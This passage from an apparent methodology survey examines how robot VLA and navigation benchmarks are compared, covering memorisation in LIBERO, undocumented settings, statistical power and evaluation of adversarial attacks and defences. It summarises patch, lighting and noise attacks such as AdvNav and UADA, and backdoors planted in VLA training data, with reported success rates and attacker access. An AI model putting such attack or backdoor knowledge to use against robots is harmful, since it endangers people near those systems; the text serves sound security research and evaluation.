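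| Finding objects in many types of building | GPT-4 and a scene generator | 4,614 scenes | No |
| Navigation by multimodal models | GPT-4 and human annotation | 328 tasks | No |

Five of the eight benchmarks test ordinary abilities, such as finding objects or planning chores. They don't measure how well a robot withstands attacks unless researchers add an attack, and each team can add its own. The survey also notes that some of the attack and defence studies it covers used benchmarks from outside embodied navigation, while others made their own data.

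The sizes don't indicate which test is more thorough. The training set of LIBERO-X contains 100 scenes, 600 tasks and 2,520 demonstrations, so a table like this one could give any of these numbers as its size. The number of tasks per scene may also differ, from one in a dataset with 4,614 scenes to dozens in a dataset with 150.

Language models helped to write four of the eight datasets. Wang and colleagues consider this approach promising when people screen the results, and it takes less work than writing everything by hand. But a team that uses the same method with a newer model will get different tasks, so others can repeat the test only if the original team releases its files. The tasks may also favour the model that wrote them. In SafeAgentBench, GPT-4 helped to write the tasks, powered many of the agents and judged their plans. Any advantage there is probably small, since GPT-4 and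 three open models behaved similarly when faced with hazards, but other datasets may not allow this comparison.

### One name, several tests

Two papers can report results on the same well-known benchmark but use different data. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) compiled a leaderboard of 657 published results for VLA models on 17 benchmarks. An AI agent went through 1,704 papers to extract the scores, and a person reviewed every entry. The researchers had to define a standard version of each benchmark before listing the results together, because papers used the same name for different tests.

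SimplerEnv covers three robot configurations whose scores can't be compared with each other. In Choi and colleagues' own runs, GR00T N1.6 scored 59.7% on a simulated Google robot and X-VLA scored 94.8% on a simulated WidowX arm. Because the robots differ, the 35-point gap is little evidence that X-VLA is better.

CALVIN has four environments, A to D. Some papers train on A, B and C and test on D, which the robot has never seen. Others train on all four and test on D, which removes the main difficulty.

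LIBERO papers report results on four or five groups of tasks, called suites, but some averages cover fewer, such as one method's three-suite average in a table in *PLaW-VLA* (2026). Leaving out a suite can reverse a ranking. In the same table, MolmoAct beats π0-FAST by 86.8% to 85.5% over four suites. Without LIBERO-Long, the suite with the longest tasks, π0-FAST would lead by 93.9% to 90.0%.

Choi and colleagues also found that 81% of more than 509 models had results on only one benchmark. Just 6% had results on three or more, and only three models had them on at least five. A model tested only on CALVIN and another tested only on LIBERO share no results, however carefully both teams worked. The leaderboard shows these gaps, but only new tests can fill them. Standard definitions also can't remove the effect of undocumented settings, which Choi and colleagues encountered when they tried to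 reproduce published scores.

The same model name, like the same dataset name, can refer to different things in different papers. In *LIBERO-Plus*, π0-FAST beats π0 by 61.6% to 53.6%, but on the 420 variants that Grachev and colleagues used, π0 wins by 42.9% to 25.7%. Chance in choosing the variants can't plausibly explain a 36-point fall in π0-FAST's score. Different trained versions or settings are more likely, especially since π0 also scored 94.2% on the original LIBERO tasks in one paper and 71.9% in the other.

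### From fixed viewpoints to real rooms

In navigation, the environment can change the task even if the routes and instructions stay the same. In R2R, a building is a network of fixed viewpoints. The agent picks a neighbouring viewpoint and arrives there instantly, so it can't hit furniture or get stuck in a doorway. In R2R-CE, the agent has to travel by small movements and turns, and may collide with things. A physical robot also has to cope with motion blur, slipping wheels and obstacles that its sensors miss. A 70% success rate therefore measures mostly the choice of direction on fixed viewpoints, but also depends on movement on a real robot.

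Wang, Sheng and colleagues tested two systems with good simulation scores on a wheeled robot in ten real places, including a library, a café, homes and a garden. One, JanusVLN, is monolithic, meaning a single model turns images and instructions directly into movements. The other, CLASH, is hierarchical. It first chooses a point to head for, and a separate controller then drives the robot there.

| | JanusVLN | CLASH |
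|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One ordinary camera view | A 360° camera, plus a laser scanner for mapping |
| Success in simulation | 61% | 66% |
| Success in real places | 22% | 51% |
| Success with a stricter stopping rule | 17% | 37% |
| Episodes with a collision | 51% | 7% |

Each system attempted 100 episodes, ten in each place, with one run per episode. A gap of 29 points is too large to be due to chance, but the test doesn't show that hierarchical designs are better in general. CLASH had a view all around it and a laser scanner to help it avoid obstacles. Wang, Sheng and colleagues warn that the result mixes the effects of design, sensors, mapping and control.

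The drop from simulation to reality also reflects several changes at once. Of the 100 instructions, 70 were step-by-step directions like those in R2R, 20 described a need, such as being tired and wanting the bed, and 10 told the robot to turn back partway. CLASH succeeded in 35% of the need-based episodes and none of the turn-back episodes. That leaves 44 successes in the 70 step-by-step episodes, or 63%, which is close to its 66% in simulation. The same calculation gives JanusVLN 15 successes in 70, or 21%. Harder instructions therefore explain most of CLASH's drop but almost none of JanusVLN's.

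Collisions probably explain much more of JanusVLN's drop. The real test ended an episode at the first collision, whereas some simulators let an agent slide along an obstacle and carry on. The stricter stopping rule in the table requires the robot to stop within 3 m of the goal and in a place that fits the instruction, so a robot told to stop outside a door fails if it stops just inside. People can judge this easily in a real building, but it is hard to define for a simulator.

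Even with the same robot and the same style of instruction, another team working in different rooms would be running only a similar test. Shared real-robot sites avoid this problem by testing all the systems in the same rooms.

### When the test resembles the training data

LIBERO is public, widely used and easy to repeat, but its test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the instruction, objects, surroundings and success rule are the same, and only the starting positions change slightly. Ide and colleagues found that in 6 of the 10 tasks in the LIBERO-Object suite, the target object is in exactly the same place in all 50 starting states. In the other four it moves by at most 1.9 cm. Each of these positions is within 5 mm of one in the training demonstrations.

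Grachev and colleagues tested how well a robot could perform by copying demonstrations. They stored about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations, each with the movements that followed it. At every step, their program found the 13 stored moments most like the current one and carried out a weighted average of their movements. It succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO episodes without training any policy. This shows that a score above 90% on LIBERO requires very little generalisation, though it doesn't prove that VLA models also copy.

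Zhou and colleagues altered the tasks to test whether trained models depended on memory. They changed the objects' appearance, the starting positions, the wording, the task itself or the surroundings, and ran 50 episodes per task. When objects moved in the LIBERO-Goal suite, the success rate fell to 0% for OpenVLA and π0, but was 38% for π0.5. In one demonstration, a model told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing reached for its usual place even though the researchers had removed it. Replacing the instruction with gibberish barely changed the movements.

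The paper's headline result, that scores fall from above 90% to 0%, describes the worst cases, mainly moved objects and altered tasks. Other changes lowered scores less. Memorisation may not be the only cause. In tests by Ide and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded 89.5% of the time with moved objects when it carried out ten actions between observations, but only 40.2% of the time when it carried out 50. A model that rarely observes the scene can miss a moved object even if it has learned more than a fixed position.

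The results in LIBERO-Plus are less uniform. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on the original tasks and 69.6% overall on the altered ones. It scored 93.3% with new backgrounds, but only 56.4% with new camera positions and 31.9% when the robot's arm started in a different pose. LIBERO-Plus also reports scores for a version of the model trained on more than 20,000 demonstrations with similar changes. With this training, the score for new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and the overall score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Both sets of scores are useful, but those from after the extra training measure performance on familiar kinds of change. A table that mixes models with and without such training compares their training data as much as their designs.

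Newer models have also beaten the 2025 results. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, including 96.2% with altered starting poses, which had been among the hardest changes. However, a high score on LIBERO-Plus does not prove that a model generalises. The copying program of Grachev and colleagues scored 82.4% on their 420 variants and beat seven of nine VLA models, so many of the altered scenes are evidently still close enough to the demonstrations for copying to work.

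Other teams have responded with harder variants. The scores of π0.5 show how much the choice of variant matters.

| Test | What changes from training | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, in Grachev and colleagues | Almost nothing | 97.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus sample, in Grachev and colleagues | One of seven kinds of change | 85.5% |
| LIBERO-MOR, in Chen and colleagues | One of 22 disturbances, at three strengths | 62.7% |
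| LIBERO-PRO, Goal suite, in Zhou and colleagues | Object positions | 38% |
| LIBERO-X, level 1 | Small changes of position | 65.2% |
| LIBERO-X, level 5 | Positions, layout, objects and wording together | 18.0% |

The six figures, all for models called π0.5 on tests derived from LIBERO, range from 18% to 98%. The model in the last two rows was also trained differently, on LIBERO-X's demonstrations. If a paper reports only "robustness on LIBERO", the result could come from any of the tests in the last five rows. Scores can vary just as widely between settings within one variant. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a different benchmark from LIBERO-PRO, OpenVLA-OFT's scores range from 0% to 96.7% across 22 settings.

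Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that variety in training data matters more than quantity. OpenVLA-OFT scored 29.0% on level 1 of LIBERO-X after training on the 2,520 LIBERO-X demonstrations, but only 0.9% after training on the much larger LIBERO-Plus set. The LIBERO-X demonstrations are more varied, but they also come from scenes that closely resemble the level 1 test, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of similarity.

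Benchmarks can keep training and test data further apart by limiting which tasks may be used for fine-tuning. *VLA-Arena*, a set of 170 tasks at three levels of difficulty, allows fine-tuning only on the easiest level. Model rankings reverse between levels, so a ranking on tasks like those in training may not hold for harder ones.

### The case for new and private data

Some questions need new data. Ordinary household tasks won't show whether a robot refuses to microwave eggs, for example, so researchers who study a new hazard have to write tasks that test for it. Purpose-built data are a problem only when researchers keep them private or test only their own method on them.

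There are good reasons to keep some data private. Recordings of real homes can reveal residents' faces, medicines and door locks, and a dataset of working attacks could help an attacker as much as a researcher. These risks justify withholding the sensitive files, but not the clean baseline, the scoring code or a list of which episodes succeeded. Vetted researchers could receive the sensitive files under an agreement.

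The strongest scientific reason to keep test data private is overfitting. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a policy on the same 100 public episodes, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. Luck alone will raise the best score to about 69%, and the team may in good faith report that version as an improvement. A test set that developers never see prevents this if each team can submit only once, but the problem returns if teams can submit without limit and see a score each time. Teams can also protect themselves by choosing settings on separate data. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* chose a baseline model's settings on a few reserved starting states, where the baseline scored 80.0%, and then reported the baseline's score of 83.25% on other starting states.

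Hidden tests take work to maintain. Lai and colleagues recommend checking whether test samples, labels or scoring rules could have leaked through training data, public examples or the AI tools used to build the benchmark. For example, a researcher who asks a commercial chatbot to write secret test tasks reveals them to the company that runs it. Lai and colleagues also count regular replacement of hidden tests among the continuing costs of running a benchmark.

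Keeping test data private also has a scientific drawback, because outsiders can't find the mistakes. Users found the irrelevant text in LIBERO-Plus's instructions because they could read the files, and they reported it on the project's public issue page. In a private benchmark, the same fault might have lowered some models' scores for years without anyone outside noticing.

A private test still permits comparison if a third party runs every system on the same hidden episodes, under the same rules and with the same limit on submissions. Competitors should have had no access to the episodes, and the third party shouldn't enter its own system. Readers can trust the ranking without seeing the episodes, but they need a description of the tasks, places and perturbations to know what the ranking covers. Publishing a few examples would help, as would releasing episodes that are no longer in use.

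If the organiser replaces the episodes, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless the organiser also reruns some older systems. Suppose system A scored 70% on last year's hidden set and system B scores 75% on this year's. If A scores 78% when rerun on this year's set, the new episodes are easier and A is still ahead. A developer's private test of its own system doesn't allow this check, even if carefully run, because no other system has attempted the same episodes.

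## Missing baselines and unequal threat models

Even when papers test on the same episodes, an attack success rate (ASR) of 60% means little by itself. Readers also need to know how often the system fails without the attack, how well it performs under a cruder disturbance, and what the attacker could see and change. The first two are baselines, which are results to compare the new one with, and the third is the threat model.

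### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Clean system | The attack caused failures that would have happened anyway |
| Random or untuned perturbation of equal strength | The attacker's careful search did damage that any disturbance would have done |
| Strongest earlier attack | The new attack is an advance |
| Undefended system under attack | The defence saved the robot, when the attack was harmless |
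| Simple defence | The problem needs a complicated defence |
| Attack adapted to the defence | The defence will stop an attacker who knows about it |

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested UADA, an attack that puts a disruptive patch in the camera's view. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on the VLA model OpenVLA and 39.45% on another, SpatialVLA. However, UADA may have had no effect on SpatialVLA. The researchers also trained a version of SpatialVLA with a backdoor, and it failed in 39.00% of episodes when nothing triggered the backdoor. The two failure rates are within 8 points of each other in all four LIBERO suites. Only the original model's score without an attack could settle whether UADA had an effect.

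Comparing an attack with an untuned perturbation shows how much the attacker's skill contributes. The lighting study by Li, Tang and colleagues included a well-matched comparison, with the same number of light switches at random or chosen moments. When an agent called SPOC had to find objects, the ASR was 60.38% under constant brightness, 85.85% with random switches and 96.23% with chosen ones, so most of the increase came from switching the light at all. When SPOC had to visit every room, choosing the moments added only about 1 percentage point over random switching.

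Tests of a defence need to report how the undefended model performs under the same attack, because some attacks don't work. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) tests a defence that compares where a model appears to see the robot's arm with the arm's position according to its joint sensors. Under a patch attack called EDPA, π0 succeeded in 94% of LIBERO-Goal episodes both with and without the defence, so this result doesn't show that the defence helps. On LIBERO-Spatial, the defence did help against a different patch, raising success from 53% to 92%, close to the 95% achieved without an attack.

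Wang, Xu and Li also compared their defence with five earlier ones. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. One earlier method, Deep kNN, flags images whose features are unlike those of normal images. On π0 it averaged 0.998 to 1.000 against three patches, slightly better than the new defence's 0.986 to 0.998. The new defence was far better when the attack added a second robot arm to the picture (0.950 against 0.713). Its advantage on π0 is therefore in detecting a disturbance that looks natural. The earlier defences had access only to the images, while the new one also had trusted joint readings. The comparison covered only detection, so it is unclear whether the new defence prevents more task failures than the earlier ones would.

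A simple defence can be a hard baseline to beat. Against the backdoor introduced by Li, Zhao and colleagues, asking a language model to screen the instructions reduced the rate of the attacker's chosen outcome from 75.35% to 54.67%. Adding random noise to the images did not help, and the rate was 75.63%. A new defence against this backdoor should have to bring the rate below 54.67%, and its evaluation should also report clean performance.

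An attacker who learns about a defence can try to get around it. Wang, Xu and Li adapted UADA in two ways, one of which assumed full knowledge of their detector. As the patches became harder to detect, their effect fell to about that of random noise. The result is encouraging, but they tested only one type of attack on one model and one LIBERO suite.

### What the attacker can see and change

Researchers usually call an attack "white-box" if it requires full access to the model's internals, and "black-box" if it uses only inputs and outputs. This difference in access can greatly affect the success rate. In *ANNIE*, which counts violations of physical safety rules, a white-box attack on a model called ACT succeeded in 50% of runs, while a version prepared on a substitute model succeeded in 10%. The white-box attack also succeeded in 10% of runs when it pushed the robot in random directions.

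The labels are too coarse to establish that two attackers had equal access. Gong and colleagues use a middle category, "gray-box", for attackers who can see some internal signals, such as a model's scores for its possible outputs. AdvNav describes its attack on VLN agents as black-box, but the attack uses the probability of every available action, so it would probably count as gray-box under that scheme. It also uses the final navigation scores, and calculating those requires knowing where the goal is. The lighting attack is also called black-box, but its attacker sees different information: the robot's position and heading.

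Attackers differ just as much in what they can change. The lighting attacker controls one light, AdvNav alters every camera image, and a backdoor attacker alters the training data. Someone who can dim a lamp can't necessarily access the camera feed, so the attack with the highest ASR isn't always the greatest risk. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) lists 29 attacks on visual perception, of which 20 are white-box and 9 are black-box. Fifteen alter the digital image and 14 the physical scene.

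Some attacks also can't run on some models, so a blank in a results table doesn't mean that the model resisted the attack. Because UADA was designed for models that choose each movement from a fixed set of values, neither Li, Zhao and colleagues nor Wang, Xu and Li tested it on their versions of π0.

A large query budget, the number of attempts an attacker is allowed, can make a threat unrealistic. AdvNav allows up to 20 rounds with 10 candidate disturbances in each, or 200 attempts on the same task. It used 6.77 rounds on average, or about 68 attempts. A simulator can repeat a task that often, but the owner of a real robot would probably notice the repetition. The attacker's goal also matters, because causing any failure is easier than causing a particular one.

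Researchers can sometimes make threat models equal by adapting an earlier attack. The BadVLA attack, for example, originally required extensive control over training, but *ATAAT* (2026), a study of backdoors in VLA models, restricted it to poisoned data or fine-tuning "to ensure fair comparison". This equalises access, but an attack may perform poorly under restrictions it wasn't designed for. Also reporting results for the original version, labelled with its greater access, would show how much the restrictions reduce its performance.

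### AdvNav and its substitute baselines

The AdvNav study, from July 2026, tested three systems on R2R. One was HAMT, a model trained for navigation. The other two were versions of MapGPT, which asks a general-purpose model to choose each move, one using Qwen3-VL and the other GPT-4V. Li, Jiang and colleagues write that earlier attacks mostly need white-box access or training for a specific model, "making direct comparison infeasible". They instead compared AdvNav against a no-attack baseline and three simpler disturbances, each tuned under the same query budget.

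| ASR | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Change in brightness | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black patch over part of the view | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
| Random-looking pixel noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

These baselines are useful because they show that AdvNav beats the best simple disturbance by 7 to 11 points, a much smaller margin than one would expect from the headline ASRs. The margin on HAMT also depends on the size of the black patch, which the researchers fixed in advance. A larger patch might have matched AdvNav, though it would have been easier to notice.

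Two further tests on HAMT separate AdvNav's search method from the type of noise it uses. In the first, a purely random search had an ASR of 23.40% and the full method had 47.87%, which fit 22 and 45 failures among 94 clean successes. In the second, a general-purpose search using the same type of noise had an ASR of 39.33%, which fits 35 failures among 89 clean successes. The paper compares this with AdvNav's 47.87%, which apparently comes from a different sample. AdvNav also had a result of 47.19%, which fits 42 failures among 89 clean successes, so its advantage over the general-purpose search was probably about seven episodes.

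### What AdvNav's three ASRs can show

The denominator of AdvNav's ASR is the number of clean successes. The paper doesn't print clean success rates, but HAMT's can be reconstructed from the results for each of the 11 buildings. Within a building, all four ASRs should be whole numbers of failures divided by the same number of clean successes. The smallest numbers that fit add up to 1,487, and they reproduce all four overall ASRs. HAMT therefore probably completed 1,487 of the 2,349 clean instructions (63.3%), and AdvNav made 739 of them fail:

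739 / 1,487 = 49.70%.

The paper's most striking result is AdvNav's ASR of 100% in one building, but based on the reconstruction, HAMT had probably completed only six instructions there.

The same method fails for MapGPT, which ran on a sample of 165 instructions, 15 per building. SPL can't exceed the success rate, so clean SPLs of 61.12 and 39.91 imply at least 101 clean successes with Qwen3-VL and 66 with GPT-4V. Given those minimums, Qwen3-VL's ASR of 65.96% fits only 141 clean successes, and GPT-4V's 87.30% fits only 126. But neither count fits that model's ASRs under the other disturbances. The clean results probably changed from run to run, as they seem to have done in the lighting study, so both denominators remain uncertain.

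Some of AdvNav's successes against MapGPT may therefore be luck, which the 0% for no attack doesn't measure. The black patch's ASR includes both chance failures and any real effect of the patch, so it gives a rough upper limit on luck, assuming the patch got as many tries as AdvNav and didn't help the agent. That ASR was 17.78% with Qwen3-VL and 27.40% with GPT-4V, so luck is unlikely to explain most of AdvNav's ASRs.

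The fairest comparison is between the two versions of MapGPT, which share the navigation program, the attack and apparently the sample. AdvNav's ASR was 21 points higher against the version with GPT-4V, although each version's ASR covers only the instructions it could complete.

Comparing either version of MapGPT with HAMT changes both the system and the set of instructions. The smaller sample probably isn't the main reason for the gap, since HAMT's ASR was also about 47% on samples of 165. SPL, which covers every instruction, gives the same order as ASR. Under AdvNav, HAMT kept 51% of its clean SPL, while MapGPT kept 29% with Qwen3-VL and 12% with GPT-4V. But the black patch reverses the order, with HAMT the most vulnerable of the three. The results support the claim that MapGPT is more vulnerable than HAMT to AdvNav's noise, but not that it is more vulnerable in general.

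### A review of 96 papers

The difficulty of comparing attacks extends well beyond navigation. For *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (June 2026), Gong and colleagues collected 290 candidate papers and kept 96. They recorded each paper's target, method, level of access and reported effect, and found four limitations in how the field evaluates its work:

- Studies use their own test setups or adapted tasks, with no shared benchmark for attacks, defences and privacy.
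- Metrics for attack success, stealth and defence are coarse or specific to one paper.
- Few studies of defences measure what the defence costs in normal performance.
- Most tests take place in simulation, on fixed datasets or on a narrow range of robots.

The third limitation the review lists is the lack of a baseline that tests the defended system with no attack. The review doesn't list unequal access as a limitation, although its tables show how common it is.

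Because the numbers weren't comparable, Gong and colleagues rated effects as high, medium or low, based on each paper's own evaluation. They describe these labels as indicators of the strength of the evidence, not as scores that readers can compare directly. This caution is justified, because 20 of the 25 security risks listed for the underlying models are rated "high" for efficacy, including both white-box backdoors and black-box attacks that only change an instruction. Readers can use the labels to find well-supported attacks but not to rank them. Gong and colleagues also chose the 96 papers to represent the main lines of research, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

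### Five studies side by side

The table compares the main studies in this section. The last column marks where two of them allow a fair comparison.

| Study | Systems | Data | Attacker's access | Main metric | Baselines | Fair comparison within this table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Jiang and colleagues (AdvNav) | HAMT, MapGPT | R2R, 11 buildings | Alters camera images; sees action probabilities and final scores | ASR among clean successes | Clean, three tuned disturbances, random search | None |
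| Li, Tang and colleagues (lighting) | SPOC, FLaRe | CHORES, three household tasks | Controls one light; sees position and heading | ASR among clean successes | Clean, random lighting, adapted texture attack | None |
| *ANNIE* | ACT, Baku | Nine purpose-built scenarios | Alters camera images; mostly full access | Share of runs that break a safety rule | Random and fixed directions, substitute-model attack | None |
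| Li, Zhao and colleagues | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA, π0-fast | LIBERO, one real arm | Varies by attack | Three kinds of ASR | Earlier attacks, simple defences | With Wang, Xu and Li, for shared attacks on OpenVLA |
| Wang, Xu and Li | OpenVLA, π0 | LIBERO, one real arm | Patch prepared on a public model | Task success, detection | Clean, undefended, earlier attacks and defences, adapted attacks | With Li, Zhao and colleagues, for shared attacks on OpenVLA |

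Only one of the ten pairs allows a fair comparison. Both papers in that pair tested the UADA, UPA and TMA patch attacks on OpenVLA in the same four LIBERO suites. In both, every episode failed under UADA and TMA. UPA's average failure rate was 94.15% in one paper and 95.25% in the other. Wang, Xu and Li prepared their patches on one suite and reused them on the other three, so the conditions weren't identical. Still, the close agreement suggests that separate teams can produce comparable results when they use the same model, data, attacks and measure of failure.

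The AdvNav and lighting studies both test navigation and define ASR in the same way, but their scores aren't directly comparable. AdvNav scored 49.70% on HAMT, and the full lighting attack scored 52.73% on FLaRe in an object-finding task. The systems, tasks, buildings and attackers all differ, so the 3-point gap doesn't show which attack is stronger or which agent is safer.

### When an attack is the first of its kind

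A team with a new type of attack may reasonably say that no earlier attack is comparable. For example, Li, Zhao and colleagues found no earlier attack on VLA models that produced a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, so comparing their backdoor with attacks that only cause failure would have been misleading.

But this reply justifies only one missing baseline. The team can still test the clean system, repeat the clean runs as often as the attack runs, and apply a random disturbance of equal strength. It can also replace its own search with a general-purpose one, as the AdvNav study did, and test a simple defence. Li, Jiang and colleagues write that AdvNav's noise "resists suppression by standard preprocessing", but they report no test of a defence. Adjusting the contrast of the images before they reach the agent would have been an obvious first test.

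Researchers can often adapt an existing attack as a baseline as well. Li, Tang and colleagues turned an earlier white-box attack on object textures into a black-box attack on wall textures, which reached ASRs of 38% to 88%. An adapted baseline makes for a weaker comparison than an attack designed for the same setting, because researchers have less incentive to tune somebody else's method. They could reduce this problem by giving both attacks the same budget and reporting how they tuned each one.

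"Infeasible" is therefore too strong a word for the comparison missing from AdvNav, at least for HAMT. HAMT's trained weights are available, so the researchers could have run a white-box attack on the same instructions and labelled it as having greater access. The comparison would have been unfair, but it would have shown how much more damage an attacker with full access could do. A white-box attack isn't possible on GPT-4V, whose weights are private, but a black-box version of an earlier attack might be.

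## Undocumented settings and statistical uncertainty

The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark if researchers use the wrong settings or if results vary by chance between runs. Readers can see when a results table is missing a baseline, but they can't tell from the table whether either problem affected a baseline's score.

### Settings that papers leave out

Choi and colleagues built vla-eval, software that connects VLA models to simulated benchmarks, and checked it by trying to reproduce published scores. They used six codebases (models with their developers' software) and three benchmarks, testing the combinations for which trained weights were public. The table lists each new score beside the published one.

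| Benchmark | Codebase | Published score | New score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (%) | OpenVLA | 76.5 | 76.2 | −0.3 |
| LIBERO (%) | π0.5 | 96.9 | 97.7 | +0.8 |
| LIBERO (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 96.7 | −0.4 |
| LIBERO (%) | GR00T N1.6 | 97.0 | 94.9 | −2.1 |
| LIBERO (%) | DB-CogACT | 94.9 | 94.7 | −0.2 |
| LIBERO (%) | X-VLA | 98.1 | 97.4 | −0.7 |
| CALVIN (subtasks of 5) | DB-CogACT | 4.06 | 4.02 | −0.04 |
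| CALVIN (subtasks of 5) | X-VLA | 4.43 | 4.30 | −0.13 |
| SimplerEnv (%) | GR00T N1.6 | 67.7 | 59.7 | −8.0 |
| SimplerEnv (%) | DB-CogACT | 69.5 | 63.5 | −6.0 |
| SimplerEnv (%) | X-VLA | 95.8 | 94.8 | −1.0 |

Most of these differences are small. GR00T's LIBERO score came from weights that other users had trained, so the 2.1-point gap is weak evidence against the published result. DB-CogACT's 6-point gap on SimplerEnv could easily be chance, because that test has only 24 episodes for each of four tasks. Choi and colleagues conclude that the published scores hold up within expected variance. That is mostly fair, but ten of the eleven new scores are lower than the published ones, which would happen only about 1% of the time if each score were equally likely to be higher or lower. Some mismatches may remain undiscovered, or some developers may have published the best of several runs.

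Getting this close took careful investigation, because a single undocumented setting could ruin a score. For example, X-VLA takes a reading of the robot's state as input along with camera images. When Choi and colleagues took that reading from the wrong source, the model's success rate on LIBERO fell from 97.8% to 42%.

Another mistake was misinterpreting the model's output. Some models output a target position for the robot's hand (an absolute action), while others output a change from its current position (a relative action). Both are lists of seven numbers, so nothing in the data distinguishes them. If the software confuses the two, the errors add up, the arm drifts away and the success rate is 0%.

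Rotations caused a less obvious problem. A 200° turn about one axis is the same as a 160° turn about the opposite axis. OpenVLA-OFT's code allows angles up to 360°, but the first version of vla-eval expressed every rotation as 180° or less. The model therefore received different numbers for the same hand orientation, and its success rate fell from 97% to 83% on LIBERO-Goal and from 95% to 56% on LIBERO-Long.

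OpenVLA's code crops each test image to its centre, a step the model's paper doesn't mention, and leaving it out lowered scores by about 3 points. GR00T needs the position and orientation of the robot's hand, but only an internal version of the SimplerEnv simulator supplied them, not the official one. Without them, GR00T's scores fell from between 30% and 55% to 0%. Choi and colleagues had to rebuild the missing parts to reach 59.7%.

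They found each of these faults by comparing intermediate values with those in the original code. Researchers who get a score of 0% at least know that something is wrong. A score of 42% or 56% is more dangerous because it could be the true score of a mediocre model, and a team running a rival's model may not look any further.

Even "default settings" can be ambiguous. The public π0.5 configuration that Ide and colleagues tested carries out 50 actions between observations, but they also cite example code from the model's developers that uses five. According to the project page of AI2's *vla-evaluation-harness*, every research team ends up maintaining its own private version of each benchmark's test code, so results diverge and one team's bug fixes don't reach the others.

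Tests on physical robots also depend on settings that are easy to overlook. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot test bench that costs about $1,050 and sits inside a photographer's light box. With the box's lights off, the ACT policy folded a towel in 7% of attempts, down from 60%. Moving the robot's wrist camera 2 cm to the left reduced π0.5's success at the same task from 100% to 40%. Each figure comes from only 15 attempts, but the drops are too large to attribute to chance.

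### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a result

Papers use "repeat", "reproduce" and "replicate" in different ways. Here, repeating a run means running it again with the same code, weights and settings. Reproducing a result means obtaining it with new code or equipment. Replicating a finding means showing that it holds under new conditions, such as in another simulator.

Repeating an evaluation with the same model can give a different result. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) ran an unchanged π0.5 twice on the same 16 simulated episodes, in which a robot had to put a box of butter on a box of raisins. It succeeded 14 times in the first run and 8 times in the second. The random seeds matched, but in this simulator matching seeds don't make two episodes identical.

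The vla-eval study reproduces only the testing of models. *RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation of robot policies, distinguishes running a released model successfully from reproducing its training. A team that retrains a model from its published description may get a different model, and the vla-eval study doesn't test for that.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues did something similar with hardware. A newcomer built a second test bench at another location, and the team ran four policies on it. On tasks like those in training, the average success rates were 22%, 28%, 32% and 54%, compared with 21%, 29%, 32% and 53% on the original bench. Results on single tasks matched less closely. π0.5 stacked blocks in 60% of attempts on the new bench and 33% on the old one, but this difference could be due to chance because the new bench had five attempts per task.

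Ide and colleagues partly replicated their LIBERO result in SimplerEnv. On LIBERO, carrying out ten actions between observations instead of 50 helped all five models that had 50 as their default. In SimplerEnv, all three combinations of model and robot did worst at the shortest interval tested. X-VLA on the WidowX arm went from 0% with five actions to 94% with 30, but on the Google robot it did best with ten. The setting therefore mattered in both simulators, but observing more often helped in some cases and hurt in others. The two simulators were also tested with different sets of models, and X-VLA had already been the exception on LIBERO.

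### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 trials. Its true success rate may well not be 50%, because a somewhat better or worse robot could easily get the same result. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how a scene will change, uses the Wilson interval. For *k* successes in *n* trials, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

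(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The interval runs from about 30% to 70% for 10 successes in 20 trials, and from 0% to 28% for no successes in 10. A defence that stops all ten attacks in a test might therefore still let through a quarter of attacks in the long run.

With many trials, the margin on either side is close to

1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 98% over the 2,000 episodes of a full LIBERO test has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points. For the difference between two such models, the margin is about 0.9 points because both scores are uncertain, so a half-point lead could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of 98.5% over 98.0%, researchers would need about 10,800 separate episodes per model. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* recommends only ten episodes per task on LIBERO, while vla-eval runs 50.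 With ten episodes on each of the 40 tasks, the margin on a score of 98% widens to about 1.4 points.

Smaller tests can support only coarse comparisons. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses ten episodes per task, which gives a margin of error of about 30 points for a single task when success is near 50%. The paper recommends at least 100 episodes per task to distinguish policies that differ by less than 10 points, but 100 is probably too few unless the episodes are paired. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. With 100 trials each, researchers would detect that difference only about a third of the time.

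Many real-robot studies use 10 to 20 trials per task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, quotes a warning from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

A sequential test lets researchers stop running trials once the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials than alternatives of equal accuracy. The stopping rule has to be part of the test, because a team that stops when its own method is ahead will find false improvements too often.

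### Comparing systems on the same episodes

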